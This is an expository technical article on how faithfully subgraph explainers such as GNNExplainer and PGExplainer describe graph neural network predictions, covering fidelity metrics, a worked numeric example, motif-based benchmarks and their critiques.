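# Faithfulness of subgraph explanations for graph neural networks

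## What a subgraph explanation is and what it has to satisfy

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and computes predictions by passing messages along the edges. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

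A trained GNN returns a prediction without reasons, and an explainer is a separate method that tries to supply them afterwards. It takes the trained GNN, an input graph and the prediction, and usually returns a small part of the graph that it identifies as responsible, called the explanation subgraph. If a GNN has classified a molecule as toxic, for example, the explanation subgraph might be a few atoms and the bonds between them.

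A reader can rely on that answer only if the atoms and bonds are really in the molecule and the model responds to them as the answer implies. The first condition can be checked by looking at the input, but the second requires an experiment on the model, and most of the difficulty is in designing that experiment.

### Graphs, messages and the computation graph

In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that might encode the atom's chemical element. The edges are represented by an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. If we number water's oxygen 1 and its hydrogens 2 and 3, the matrix has a 1 at positions (1,2), (1,3), (2,1) and (3,1). It has a 0 at (2,3) because the two hydrogens aren't bonded to each other.

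A GNN works through such a graph in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer into three steps:

1. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from the current vectors of both.
2. Each node combines the messages from its neighbours into one, for instance by adding them up.
3. Each node computes a new vector for itself from its old vector and the combined message.

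Every node uses the same learned functions, so one trained network can run on molecules of any size. After one layer, the oxygen's vector reflects both hydrogens. After two layers, each hydrogen's vector also reflects the other hydrogen, through the oxygen. After k layers, a node's vector reflects information from up to k steps away. The network classifies a single node from that node's final vector, and a whole graph from one vector that pools the final vectors of all its nodes.

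The nodes and edges that feed a given prediction make up its computation graph. When a two-layer GNN makes a prediction about one atom, the computation graph extends two bonds from that atom, so a bond five steps away cannot affect the prediction. When the prediction is about the whole molecule, the computation graph is the whole molecule, because the pooling step uses every atom. Ying and colleagues base their explainer on the observation that the computation graph and its node features contain all the information the GNN uses, so an explanation needs to include only parts of these.

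### The subgraph requirement

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *GANExplainer*, give the plainest statement of the first demand: the explanation must be a real subgraph, with only vertices and edges that the input graph has. Write the input as G = (V, E), with V the nodes and E the edges, and the explanation as S = (V_S, E_S). The requirement is then

V_S ⊆ V and E_S ⊆ E.

*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) adds that the nodes and edges in S keep the features they had in G. For example, an explainer may leave out a carbon atom but may not change it to nitrogen.

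The same condition can be written in terms of adjacency matrices. If A is the input's matrix and A_S is the explanation's, then A_S[j,k] ≤ A[j,k] for every pair j, k. The explanation can keep or drop any edge in the input, but it cannot add one. For example, an explanation of a prediction about water cannot have a 1 at (2,3), because that would add a bond between the hydrogens. The inequality also covers the soft masks that many explainers return, which give each existing edge a weight between 0 and 1. Ying and colleagues apply the inequality to the computation graph, which is a little stricter for a prediction about a single node because it also rules out real edges beyond the network's reach.

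A subgraph explanation can contain only edges from the input graph, because it has to explain why the model made this prediction on this input. An explanation with any other edge describes a different molecule. The prediction is a function of the messages that the network computed, and an edge that is absent from the input carried no message, so it cannot have contributed.

This argument assumes that messages travel only along input edges, which is not true of every GNN. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) point to architectures with virtual nodes, which are added nodes through which information can pass between atoms that share no bond. For those models, it would make sense to count the added links as part of the input before defining its subgraphs.

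Predictions that depend on something missing are harder to explain with a subgraph. A model might class a molecule as harmless because it lacks a certain chemical group, and no subgraph can contain a group that isn't there. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) include a synthetic version of this problem in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. Some nodes in a directed graph are infected, and a node gets the label "2" if no infected node can reach it in two steps or fewer. They take the correct explanation for that label to be every path of up to two steps that leads into the node, since the network has to check all of them to rule out an infection. This explanation is still a subgraph, but it is as large as the computation graph.

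Other questions allow answers with edges that are not in the input graph. For example, the smallest change that would flip a prediction can be adding a bond. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* calls an answer to this question a counterfactual explanation and requires it to be close to the input graph, but not necessarily a subgraph of it.

A subgraph explanation can be node-induced or edge-induced. A node-induced subgraph consists of a set of nodes and every input edge between them, while an edge-induced subgraph consists of a set of edges and their endpoints. If an explanation selects five of the six bonds in a ring of six carbon atoms, the edge-induced subgraph is an open chain. That chain contains all six carbons, so the node-induced subgraph on the same atoms includes the sixth bond and is the closed ring. Both are subgraphs of the molecule, but a chemist would be unlikely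 to treat them as the same explanation.

The difference affects published comparisons, which often put explainers that score edges in the same table as explainers that choose nodes. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced the node-choosing explainer SubgraphX, converts other explainers' edge explanations into nodes by taking the endpoints of the important edges. Longa and colleagues instead give each node the average weight of its edges. Either conversion can bring back edges that the original explainer left out, as with the sixth bond of the ring, and the score then depends partly on the conversion.

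### Fid+, Fid− and sparsity

A real subgraph can still be the wrong one. Testing whether the model depends on it means changing the input and running the model again. Let p(G) be the probability that the model gives, on the whole graph, to the class it predicted. Let G \ S be the complement, the part of the input that the explanation leaves out. The two standard scores are

Fid− = p(G) − p(S)

Fid+ = p(G) − p(G \ S)

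with the class held fixed throughout. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, set out both, averaged over the test graphs. Fid− is the keep-only test. If the explanation holds what the model needed, the prediction should barely move when everything else goes, so a low value indicates sufficiency. Fid+ is the removal test. If the model needed the explanation, taking it away should hurt, so a high value indicates necessity.

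Both scores also have a label version, which records only whether the predicted class changes. Label Fid+ is the share of test graphs whose predicted class changes when the explanation is removed, and label Fid− is the share whose predicted class changes when only the explanation is kept. Yuan and colleagues note that the probability version is more sensitive. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 does not change the label. Li, Zhou and colleagues report prediction agreement, the share of test graphs for which the explanation alone produces the original class. This equals one minus label Fid−, so it also misses probability changes that leave the class the same.

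Studies differ in the reference they use to measure change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey that shares its main title with Yuan and colleagues' survey, define their keep-only score against each graph's true label, so the score also depends on the model's accuracy. The original prediction is the better reference for explaining a model, since a mistaken prediction needs explaining at least as much as a correct one.

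Neither Fid+ nor Fid− means much without the size of the explanation. An explainer that returns the entire input gets a perfect Fid− for no work. Sparsity measures the share of the input that the explanation leaves out:

Sparsity = 1 − (size of S) / (size of G).

Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, for instance by letting each one keep the same percentage of the graph. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still follows this practice when comparing its method with older ones, using a protocol from *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating GNN explainers. Longa and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by cutting each soft mask at 99 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, and averaging the change in prediction over all the resulting subgraphs.

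Equal sparsity is only a rough control for comparing explanations. Li, Yang and colleagues object that dropping half the graph may not affect the prediction for a node with many neighbours but may severely distort it for a node with few, so the same percentage can be a harder test for some nodes than for others. The unit also matters, since they count edges while SubgraphX counts nodes.

Papers use different names for these scores. Fid+ usually means the removal test and Fid− the keep-only test, as in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* by Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026). But the SubgraphX paper calls the removal test "Fidelity". Li, Yang and colleagues do the same and call the keep-only test "Inverse Fidelity", with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Longa and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for removal. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) describes Fid+ as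 a measure of whether an explanation is "sufficient", the word that usually goes with Fid−. Li, Zhou and colleagues use "explanation accuracy" to mean prediction agreement, whereas in both surveys "accuracy" means a match with a known correct answer. Readers who rely on the names alone can easily swap Fid+ and Fid−, but the formula shows which test is meant because it specifies which part of the graph the model still receives.

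### A worked example

Suppose node v has three neighbours, a, b and c, with features 2, 1 and −1. A one-layer model adds up the neighbours' features, leaving out v's own, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The sum is 2, so the model gives v a 0.881 probability of belonging to the positive class.

The example uses a plain sum because removing an edge could mean deleting it from the graph or only blocking its message, and Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent when a model adds up messages with fixed weights. Here are the scores for five candidate explanations, with sparsity counted in edges.

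| Explanation | Probability, explanation only | Fid− | Probability, explanation removed | Fid+ | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v–a | 0.881 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.67 |
| v–b | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.67 |
| v–c | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.953 | −0.072 | 0.67 |
| v–a, v–b | 0.953 | −0.072 | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.33 |
| all three edges | 0.881 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0 |

The edge v–a does well because it reproduces the prediction exactly on its own, and removing it leaves the model's output at 0.500, which favors neither class. If sparsity were counted in nodes, it would be 0.50, because the explanation keeps two of the four nodes.

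The last row is the whole input and explains nothing, yet it has the same Fid− and Fid+ as v–a, so only sparsity distinguishes them.

Nodes b and c both sent messages, but the messages cancelled, which is why the first row shows a zero. Deleting v–b alone lowers the probability to 0.731, and deleting v–c alone raises it to 0.953. Fid− only tests deleting the whole complement at once, which happens to leave the output unchanged in this graph. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if *no* change to the complement changes the output. The explanation v–a is therefore not strictly sufficient, even though its Fid− is perfect.

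Keeping only v–a and v–b makes the model more confident than it was on the full input, so Fid− is negative, at −0.072. Averages can also be negative. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, SubgraphX averages −0.109 on a set of tweets. Longa and colleagues consider a negative value good, because the explanation has filtered out parts of the graph that weighed against the class. Azzolin and colleagues define the score with an absolute value, so −0.072 becomes a small fault. The absolute value is better if the aim is to explain the prediction the model actually made, because v–c lowered that prediction to 0.881 and an explanation without v–c leaves out this effect.

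The label version is even less strict. If the explanation keeps only edge v–b, the model still predicts the positive class, so label Fid− is zero and prediction agreement is perfect, even though the larger message came from node a.

An explainer might return an edge that is not in the input graph, from v to a non-neighbour d with feature 2. On that edge alone, the model gives 0.881, so Fid− is zero. The explanation passes the keep-only test as well as v–a does, even though d sent no message to v in this input. The removal test would expose the invented edge, because there is nothing to remove and Fid+ is zero. But the explainer could instead return the real edge v–a together with an invented edge to a non-neighbour whose feature is 0. Keeping only those two edges gives 0.881, and removing them from the input deletes v–a and gives 0.500. These scores are identical to those of v–a alone, so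 only a comparison with the adjacency matrix reveals the invented edge. Conversely, v–c is a real subgraph that fails both tests. A method that guarantees a real subgraph therefore does not guarantee fidelity, or vice versa.

An explainer can also do well on sufficiency and badly on necessity, on trained models as well as toy ones. Yuan and colleagues ran several explainers on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph is a random base with either a house shape or a five-node cycle attached, and the model has to tell which. When the explanations left out 60 or 70% of each graph, PGExplainer had the best score of all the methods on the keep-only test (Fid− of 0.023). On the removal test, it scored far worse than edges picked at random (Fid+ of 0.113, compared with 0.490).

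Most explainers beat the random baseline, which Yuan and colleagues take as support for the metrics. The size of that baseline suggests some caution, however. If deleting random edges lowers the model's confidence by about half, part of any high Fid+ may come from distribution shift, meaning that the model is reacting to damaged graphs of a kind absent from its training data.

### Fidelity, plausibility and the word "faithful"

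Papers in this field use "faithful" and related terms to mean different things. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it highlights all and only the elements that are truly relevant to the prediction, which is a claim about the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues criticize XGNN, a method that generates typical graphs for a class, because it may lack "local fidelity". They mean that its explanations may not occur in the input graph, so their term refers to the subgraph requirement. As the worked example showed, a graph can lack this "local fidelity" and still have a Fid− of zero.

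Plausibility is a separate property, which measures how well an explanation matches what people believe the right answer to be. Scoring it requires a known answer. Li, Yang and colleagues compute the share of the explanation's edges that belong to the known pattern. Longa and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, which here amounts to the chance that a node from the known pattern gets a higher weight than a node from outside it. Neither calculation runs the model, so the model affects the score only through the explainer.

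For synthetic graphs, the known answer is the shape that the designers attached. For real molecules, it comes from chemistry and may not match what the model uses. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, Yuan and colleagues name carbon rings and NO2 groups as the patterns to look for. Li, Zhou and colleagues, working with the similar Mutagenicity set, point out that carbon rings occur in both classes and so do not separate them. A GNN could therefore reasonably learn to rely on NO2 alone. A correct explanation of that GNN would leave out the ring, but would score lower on plausibility if the known answer included it. Li, Yang and colleagues object more generally that if people already knew how the model reasons, they would not need to explain it.

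Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and scored the explanations for plausibility and fidelity. On whole-graph classification, the pairing of explainer and architecture with the highest plausibility used an explainer based on simple gradients, while the pairing with the highest fidelity used Integrated Gradients. Averaged over architectures, SubgraphX came first on both scores. The two scores agreed fairly well, but the study's design favoured agreement. The test graphs had clean, planted patterns, and the models being explained had to reach 95% training accuracy. A model that classifies such graphs almost perfectly has probably learned the planted pattern, so an explanation that matches the pattern will tend to match the model too.

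Explanations matter most when that assumption fails. Suppose a GNN predicts mutagenicity from a quirk in how the dataset was built. An explainer that correctly points to the quirk will score worse on plausibility than one that highlights NO2 groups whatever the model does. Someone who relied on plausibility scores to choose an explainer for debugging the model would pick the second one and be misled.

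## GNNExplainer: a learned weight on each existing edge

Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer to explain a prediction by any message-passing GNN without retraining it. The method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge in the computation graph, then drops the edges with low weights. The weights cannot add edges, so the result is always a subgraph of the input. Its fidelity is less certain because the optimization runs the model on the weighted graph, while the reader receives the subgraph left after the low-weight edges are dropped.

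### The objective

The starting point is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a candidate subgraph S and the model's prediction Y,

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

H is entropy, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Training has already fixed the model, so H(Y) is constant and the best S is the one that minimizes H(Y | S), the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only S. Ying and colleagues also cap the size of S at K_M, because nothing in the formula keeps S small.

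Entropy measures how certain the model is, but not which class it is certain of. In the worked example, keeping only v–b gives the positive class a probability of 0.731, and keeping only v–c gives it 0.269. The entropy is identical, although v–c favours the opposite class. The version that Ying and colleagues optimize avoids this problem by fixing the class and minimizing

−log p(S),

where p(S) is again the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. This is a keep-only test, like Fid−, but it has no term for matching the original probability. The loss keeps falling as p(S) rises past p(G), so an explanation that makes the model overconfident scores better than one that reproduces its output.

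### Fractional edges

An explainer could in principle try every subgraph. Node v has three edges, so there are only 2³ = 8 sets of edges to test, but a computation graph with 50 edges has more than a quadrillion. Gradient descent avoids such a search by making many small adjustments. It can't adjust an edge that is either present or absent, so Ying and colleagues let each entry of the explanation's adjacency matrix take any value from 0 to 1, subject to

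A_S[j,k] ≤ A_c[j,k] for every pair j, k,

where A_c is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Ying and colleagues asked why they needed to restrict weights to existing edges, since a subgraph satisfies this constraint by definition. That is true when each edge is either kept or removed, but with fractional weights the result is no longer a subgraph in the ordinary sense. Without the constraint, a weight of 0.3 could appear between the two hydrogen atoms in water, which are not bonded to each other.

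We can read the fractions as probabilities. If v–a has weight 0.6, a randomly drawn subgraph includes v–a 60% of the time, independently of the other edges. The ideal loss would be an average over all subgraphs drawn this way. GNNExplainer instead runs the model once, on the average graph, in which each edge has its fractional weight.

The two calculations can give different answers. With weights of 0.6 on v–a, 0.8 on v–b and 0 on v–c, a random subgraph contains both v–a and v–b 48% of the time, only v–a 12%, only v–b 32% and neither 8%. The model's average probability over those subgraphs is 0.837, but on the average graph it gives 0.881. Ying and colleagues describe their substitute as an upper bound on the ideal loss, assuming convexity, which they acknowledge does not hold for neural networks. For a convex loss, however, Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound. In this example the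 substitute loss is 0.127 and the true average is 0.194, so the substitute understates the average loss over the subgraphs.

Another reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper objected to treating the edges as independent. Suppose a signal can reach a node by either of two routes, each with two edges. A sensible distribution would produce subgraphs that contain one complete route or the other. Independent probabilities of 0.5 also produce subgraphs with only one edge from each route, which no signal can get through.

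### Why the mask cannot invent an edge

To enforce the constraint, GNNExplainer computes the weighted matrix as

A_S = A_c ⊙ σ(M).

Here M is a matrix of adjustable numbers, one for each pair of nodes. The logistic function σ turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

For water, the entry for the two hydrogens is 0 × σ(M[2,3]), which is zero for any M[2,3]. The entry for the oxygen and the first hydrogen is 1 × σ(M[1,2]), which lies between 0 and 1. This is true at every step of the optimization. A penalty would be weaker because it would discourage invented edges but could still allow them. GANExplainer, a later method, also restricts its weight matrix to the input's edges.

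He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the loss that popular software minimizes. In the notation used here, it is

−log p(A_c ⊙ σ(M)) + α × (sum of the weights) + β × (average entropy of the weights).

The α term is the size penalty, which lowers every weight that doesn't raise the probability enough to offset it. The β term is the entropy penalty, which for a single weight w equals −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w). This is zero when w is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so the penalty favours weights near 0 or 1, where the weighted graph is closest to an actual subgraph.

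GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features, such as the numbers that encode an atom's element. Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn at random from the data rather than with zero, because zero can itself be informative. A feature then counts as important only if the prediction gets worse when its value is replaced this way.

### Which edges the loss selects

He et al. prove that, for a GNN with one linear layer, the mutual-information objective is highest when the explanation contains every edge that raises the predicted class's score and no others. In the worked example those edges are v–a and v–b, so the objective is highest for the overconfident explanation, which has a Fid− of −0.072.

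The size penalty, whose coefficient α is set by the user, can change that answer. With α = 0.005, the value that Ying and colleagues used, the best weights are still 1 on v–a, 1 on v–b and 0 on v–c. With any α between about 0.12 and 0.24, the best choice is v–a alone, which reproduces 0.881 exactly. The entropy penalty is zero for both, so it does not affect the choice.

Edge v–c gets a weight of zero either way, just like an edge that carried no message, even though its message lowered the prediction. He and colleagues trace this to the optimization, which follows the sign of each edge's gradient. The sign shows whether the output rises or falls as the edge's weight grows. If the gradient is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, the best weight is 1, and if it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. In networks with several layers, the gradient need not keep the same sign over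 that range, but He and colleagues found that it does surprisingly often. They also point out that running the explainer again with the other class as the target reveals the edges that counted against the prediction.

### Connected and disconnected explanations

For a prediction about a single node, the high-weight edges tend to form one connected piece. A message from a distant edge has to pass through the edges between it and the target node. If those intermediate edges have weights near zero, the distant edge has almost no effect on the output, so the size penalty lowers its weight too.

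For a prediction about a whole graph, the pooling step combines every node's final vector, so two NO2 groups at opposite ends of a molecule can both raise the probability of "mutagenic" even if none of the bonds between them matter to the prediction. Ying and colleagues accept that such an explanation may be disconnected, but suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the application calls for a single functional group. They followed this rule in their graph-classification experiments, but it can discard a group that the model used.

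Even when GNNExplainer explains a single node, the subgraph only tends to be connected. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, tested GNNExplainer and four other explainers on a model simple enough that the researchers could prove which edges matter. Explainers often gave a high score to an edge between a node two steps from the target and a node one step away, even though the edge from the nearer node to the target was unimportant. Nerini and colleagues correct this afterwards by lowering an edge's score if the next edge towards the target scores below a threshold (0.5 for GNNExplainer).

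### From weights to a subgraph

The constraint A_S[j,k] ≤ A_c[j,k] rules out edges absent from A_c, but it allows fractional weights, so GNNExplainer applies a threshold at the end to decide which edges are in the explanation. Ying and colleagues choose the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size K_M, and keep all edges tied at that threshold.

The threshold makes a difference only if some weights have not settled at 0 or 1. This can happen because a run starts from random weights and stops after a set number of steps. Ying and colleagues used 100 to 300 steps, while Nerini and colleagues used 10,000 because the results kept improving.

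Suppose a run on the worked example stops with weights of 0.6 on v–a, 0.8 on v–b and practically 0 on v–c. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the model gives 0.881, the same as its original output. Thresholding then sets the weights of the two remaining edges back to 1.

| What the model receives | Sum | Probability | Difference from 0.881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |
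| Threshold 0.7: v–b only | 1 | 0.731 | −0.150 |
| Threshold 0.5: v–a and v–b | 3 | 0.953 | +0.072 |

The weighted graph passes the keep-only test perfectly, but neither subgraph does. Edge v–a alone would pass it, but no threshold can return only that edge because v–b has the higher weight. The ranking also misrepresents the edges' influence. In the weighted graph, v–a contributes 1.2 to the sum and v–b only 0.8, but thresholding uses only the weights, not the messages they multiply.

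A conference reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper called the threshold arbitrary and asked how it affected the different explainers. Longa and colleagues average over many thresholds, which makes a score less dependent on any one of them. Averaging does not help here because every threshold uses the same ranking.

### Introduced evidence

Fractional edge weights can also mislead, because any weight other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the input did not have. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem.

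In a small variation on the worked example, a model labels a node positive only if its neighbours' features add up to between 0.5 and 1.5. One node has two neighbours with features 2 and −1, so the sum is 1 and the label is positive. Both edges are necessary, because either one alone gives a sum outside the range. But a weight of 0.5 on the first edge and 0 on the second also gives 1. The first edge then looks sufficient, although this is only because halving its contribution lowers the sum by 1, just as the second edge did. At full weight, the first edge alone gives a sum of 2 and the wrong label.

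In the earlier example, the weights correctly indicated two edges the model had used, but thresholding spoiled the explanation. Here the weights indicate the wrong explanation, so a better threshold cannot fix it. The entropy penalty makes fractional weights less likely, but Yuan and colleagues note that GNNExplainer's final masks are still soft, so the problem can still occur. PGExplainer, its best-known successor, reduces the problem by sampling weights that are nearly 0 or 1 during training.

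### The planted-motif experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic graphs in which they had planted motifs, small shapes that determine the nodes' labels. In BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and added some random edges. The GNN had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles and 3-by-3 grids, respectively, to a binary tree.

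For each explained node, they treated the edges of the planted motif as the correct answer and checked whether the explainer gave those edges higher weights than the others. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest set. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) lists scores for three of the datasets, where 1 means that every motif edge ranks above every other edge:

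| Explainer | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.882 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

On Tree-Grid, 0.875 is 31% higher than 0.667, so the 43.0% is presumably the gain over the other baseline, which ranked edges by the attention weights of a separately trained network.

Ying and colleagues also ran GNNExplainer on 4,337 molecules and 2,000 Reddit discussions. They showed examples of the explanations but gave no scores. In the molecules, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the NH2 and NO2 groups. In the Reddit question-and-answer threads, it picked out two or three users who had each replied to many others.

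These were reasonable first experiments, and they showed that the weights were far from random. But the score measures plausibility rather than fidelity. It also uses the weights before thresholding, so a ranking could score well even if the final subgraph did not reproduce the prediction.

### What if the model does not use the motif?

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that this way of scoring can penalize an explainer for a correct explanation. Chaszczewicz sets out their reasons in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The first is that a model with two classes needs evidence for only one of them. It can predict "cycle" by default and "house" only when it detects a house, so a correct explainer would not highlight the cycle.

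*DT+GNN* (2022) builds a GNN out of decision trees so that people can read the rules it has learned. Given graphs with either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognize houses and treated cycles as "not houses".

A model may also need only part of the motif. On a Tree-Cycles task, the network in *DT+GNN* detects nodes that have two neighbours, which are common in cycles and rare in binary trees. It can check a node's neighbours for this property in two layers. Messages from the far side of a six-node cycle need a third layer to arrive, so two of the six edges are not used. An explainer that correctly leaves them out would get a lower score for missing a third of the motif.

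The opposite error is also possible, since an explainer can find the motif without learning anything about the model. Chaszczewicz reports that in *GraphFramEx*'s experiments, simple baselines almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets. One of those baselines was PageRank, which scores nodes by their position in the graph and doesn't use the GNN. If a method can score well without using the model, a high score isn't good evidence that an explanation describes the model.

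*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) deliberately created the mismatch. In its MixMotif dataset, the type of base graph can be correlated with the type of motif, so a GNN can learn to rely on the base. A good explanation of a GNN trained on the biased data should reveal that shortcut. PGExplainer returned much the same motifs as it had for the unbiased model, so it would have scored well on motif recovery without revealing the bias.

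### Replies to the objection

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers some support for motif scores. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, explainers that recovered the known pattern also tended to do well on a combined test of necessity and sufficiency. Like the agreement that Longa and colleagues found, this result can't show what happens when a model has not learned the intended pattern.

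Faber and colleagues favoured better synthetic data over fidelity scores. They pointed out that if a class depends on motif A *or* motif B and a graph contains both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both would wrongly appear unimportant in a removal test. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three new synthetic benchmarks, infection, community and saturation. According to Chaszczewicz, no explainer mastered all three.

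Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, took the same approach with ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs designed to avoid redundant motifs and answers that a trivial baseline could find. They tested eight explainers, including GNNExplainer, and scored both motif recovery and a version of the keep-only test. No explainer did well on every measure. Explanations were much less faithful when the planted shape was a house than when it was a triangle, which suggests that success on small motifs is weak evidence of success on larger ones. Better data makes a model more likely to learn the intended pattern, but the evaluator still has to assume that it did.

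*A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* avoids that assumption by using hand-built classifiers to test whether explainers find the node features that matter. Nerini and colleagues do the same for edges. Their GNN passes labels between neighbours and predicts the majority label. They call a set of edges important if removing all of it lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.5 or less, but removing only part of it does not. An edge is important if it belongs to any such set.

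In the worked example, this definition picks out only v–a, the edge that the threshold of 0.7 discarded. On the models that Nerini and colleagues built, no explainer always found the important edges. This test is fairer than motif recovery because the model itself determines which edges are important. However, it covers only models simple enough for such a proof, and a trained GNN may not behave like them.

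Researchers still use planted motifs to evaluate explanations. Tortorella (2025) says the usual evaluation starts with datasets whose correct explanations are already marked, and *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) scores GNNExplainer by how highly it ranks the nodes of planted motifs. In that experiment, the weights are on nodes instead of edges, and the paper calls the score "plausibility".

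## PGExplainer: from edge weights to yes-or-no choices

GNNExplainer's weighted graph can pass the keep-only test even when the subgraph given to the reader fails it. One remedy is to train the explainer on graphs in which each edge is either present or absent. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) moved towards this with PGExplainer, which treats each edge of the input as a separate coin flip with its own probability of "keep". It learns those probabilities from the model's response to the graphs that the flips produce. Only edges in the input can be kept, so the explanation is always a real subgraph. In the published experiments, however, the flips were much softer than yes or no, giving edges fractional weights. Later researchers have either hardened the edges or trained a model that can handle soft ones.

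### One network for all edges

GNNExplainer runs a new optimization for every prediction. PGExplainer trains one small neural network, with a hidden layer of 64 units, and uses it for every edge in every graph. For an edge between nodes i and j, the network takes the final vectors that the GNN has computed for i and j and returns a score ω. When the prediction concerns a single node v, the network also takes v's vector, because an edge that matters for one node's label may be irrelevant to another's. The probability of keeping the edge is then

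θ = σ(ω) = 1/(1 + e^−ω).

The flips are independent, so the probability of drawing a particular subgraph is the product of θ over the edges it contains and 1 − θ over the edges it leaves out.

The loss compares the model's output on a sampled graph S with its output on the whole input G, summed over the classes c:

−Σ_c p_c(G) log p_c(S).

This loss is lowest when the two outputs are equal, whereas GNNExplainer's loss rewards overconfidence. In the worked example, keeping only v–a reproduces the original output and gives a loss of 0.365, lower than the 0.406 from keeping both v–a and v–b.

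Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph in a single pass. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, but they counted GNNExplainer's optimization time and not PGExplainer's training time. They justify leaving out the training time by showing that PGExplainer gives fairly good results after training on a small number of examples.

Sharing one network has a drawback. If a molecule has two NO2 groups in symmetrical positions, the GNN computes the same vectors for both, so the shared network gives their bonds the same scores. PGExplainer then has no basis for returning only one group, even if one is enough for the prediction.

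### What the temperature does

A coin flip gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the outcome as it was. PGExplainer therefore replaces each flip with a draw from the binary concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in that Maddison, Mnih and Teh described in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016). The weight of an edge is

ê = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ),

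where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is a setting called the temperature. All the randomness is in ε. For any given ε, the weight is a smooth function of ω, so gradient descent can adjust the network that produced ω.

Take an edge with θ = 0.6, which means ω = 0.405. Two draws of ε give these weights:

| Temperature | Weight if ε = 0.7 | Weight if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
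| 2 | 0.652 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.273 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Lowering the temperature pushes each weight away from 0.5 without changing which side of 0.5 it falls on. At every temperature, this edge gets a weight above 0.5 on 60% of draws. As τ approaches zero, the weights above 0.5 approach 1 and the rest approach 0, so the draw becomes the original coin flip.

A low temperature gives a poor gradient. The slope of the weight with respect to ω is ê(1 − ê)/τ, which for the draw with ε = 0.7 is 0.11 at a temperature of 2 but only about 0.00004 at 0.1. Raising the temperature gives better-behaved gradients, but for a different objective. *The Concrete Distribution* describes them as unbiased for the softened objective and biased for the discrete one.

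Luo and colleagues chose the better-behaved gradients. They lowered the temperature from 5 to 2 during training because they found that relatively high temperatures worked well. At a temperature of 2, an edge with even odds gets a weight below 0.1 or above 0.9 on only 2.4% of draws. Weights can still be extreme if ω is far from zero, which an entropy penalty like GNNExplainer's encourages. But sampling alone does not make the weights nearly binary at these settings, so introduced evidence (fractional weights that add meaning the input did not have) remains possible. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sampled weight of zero as masking out an edge, but the formula never returns exactly zero, so every edge passes on some of its message during training.

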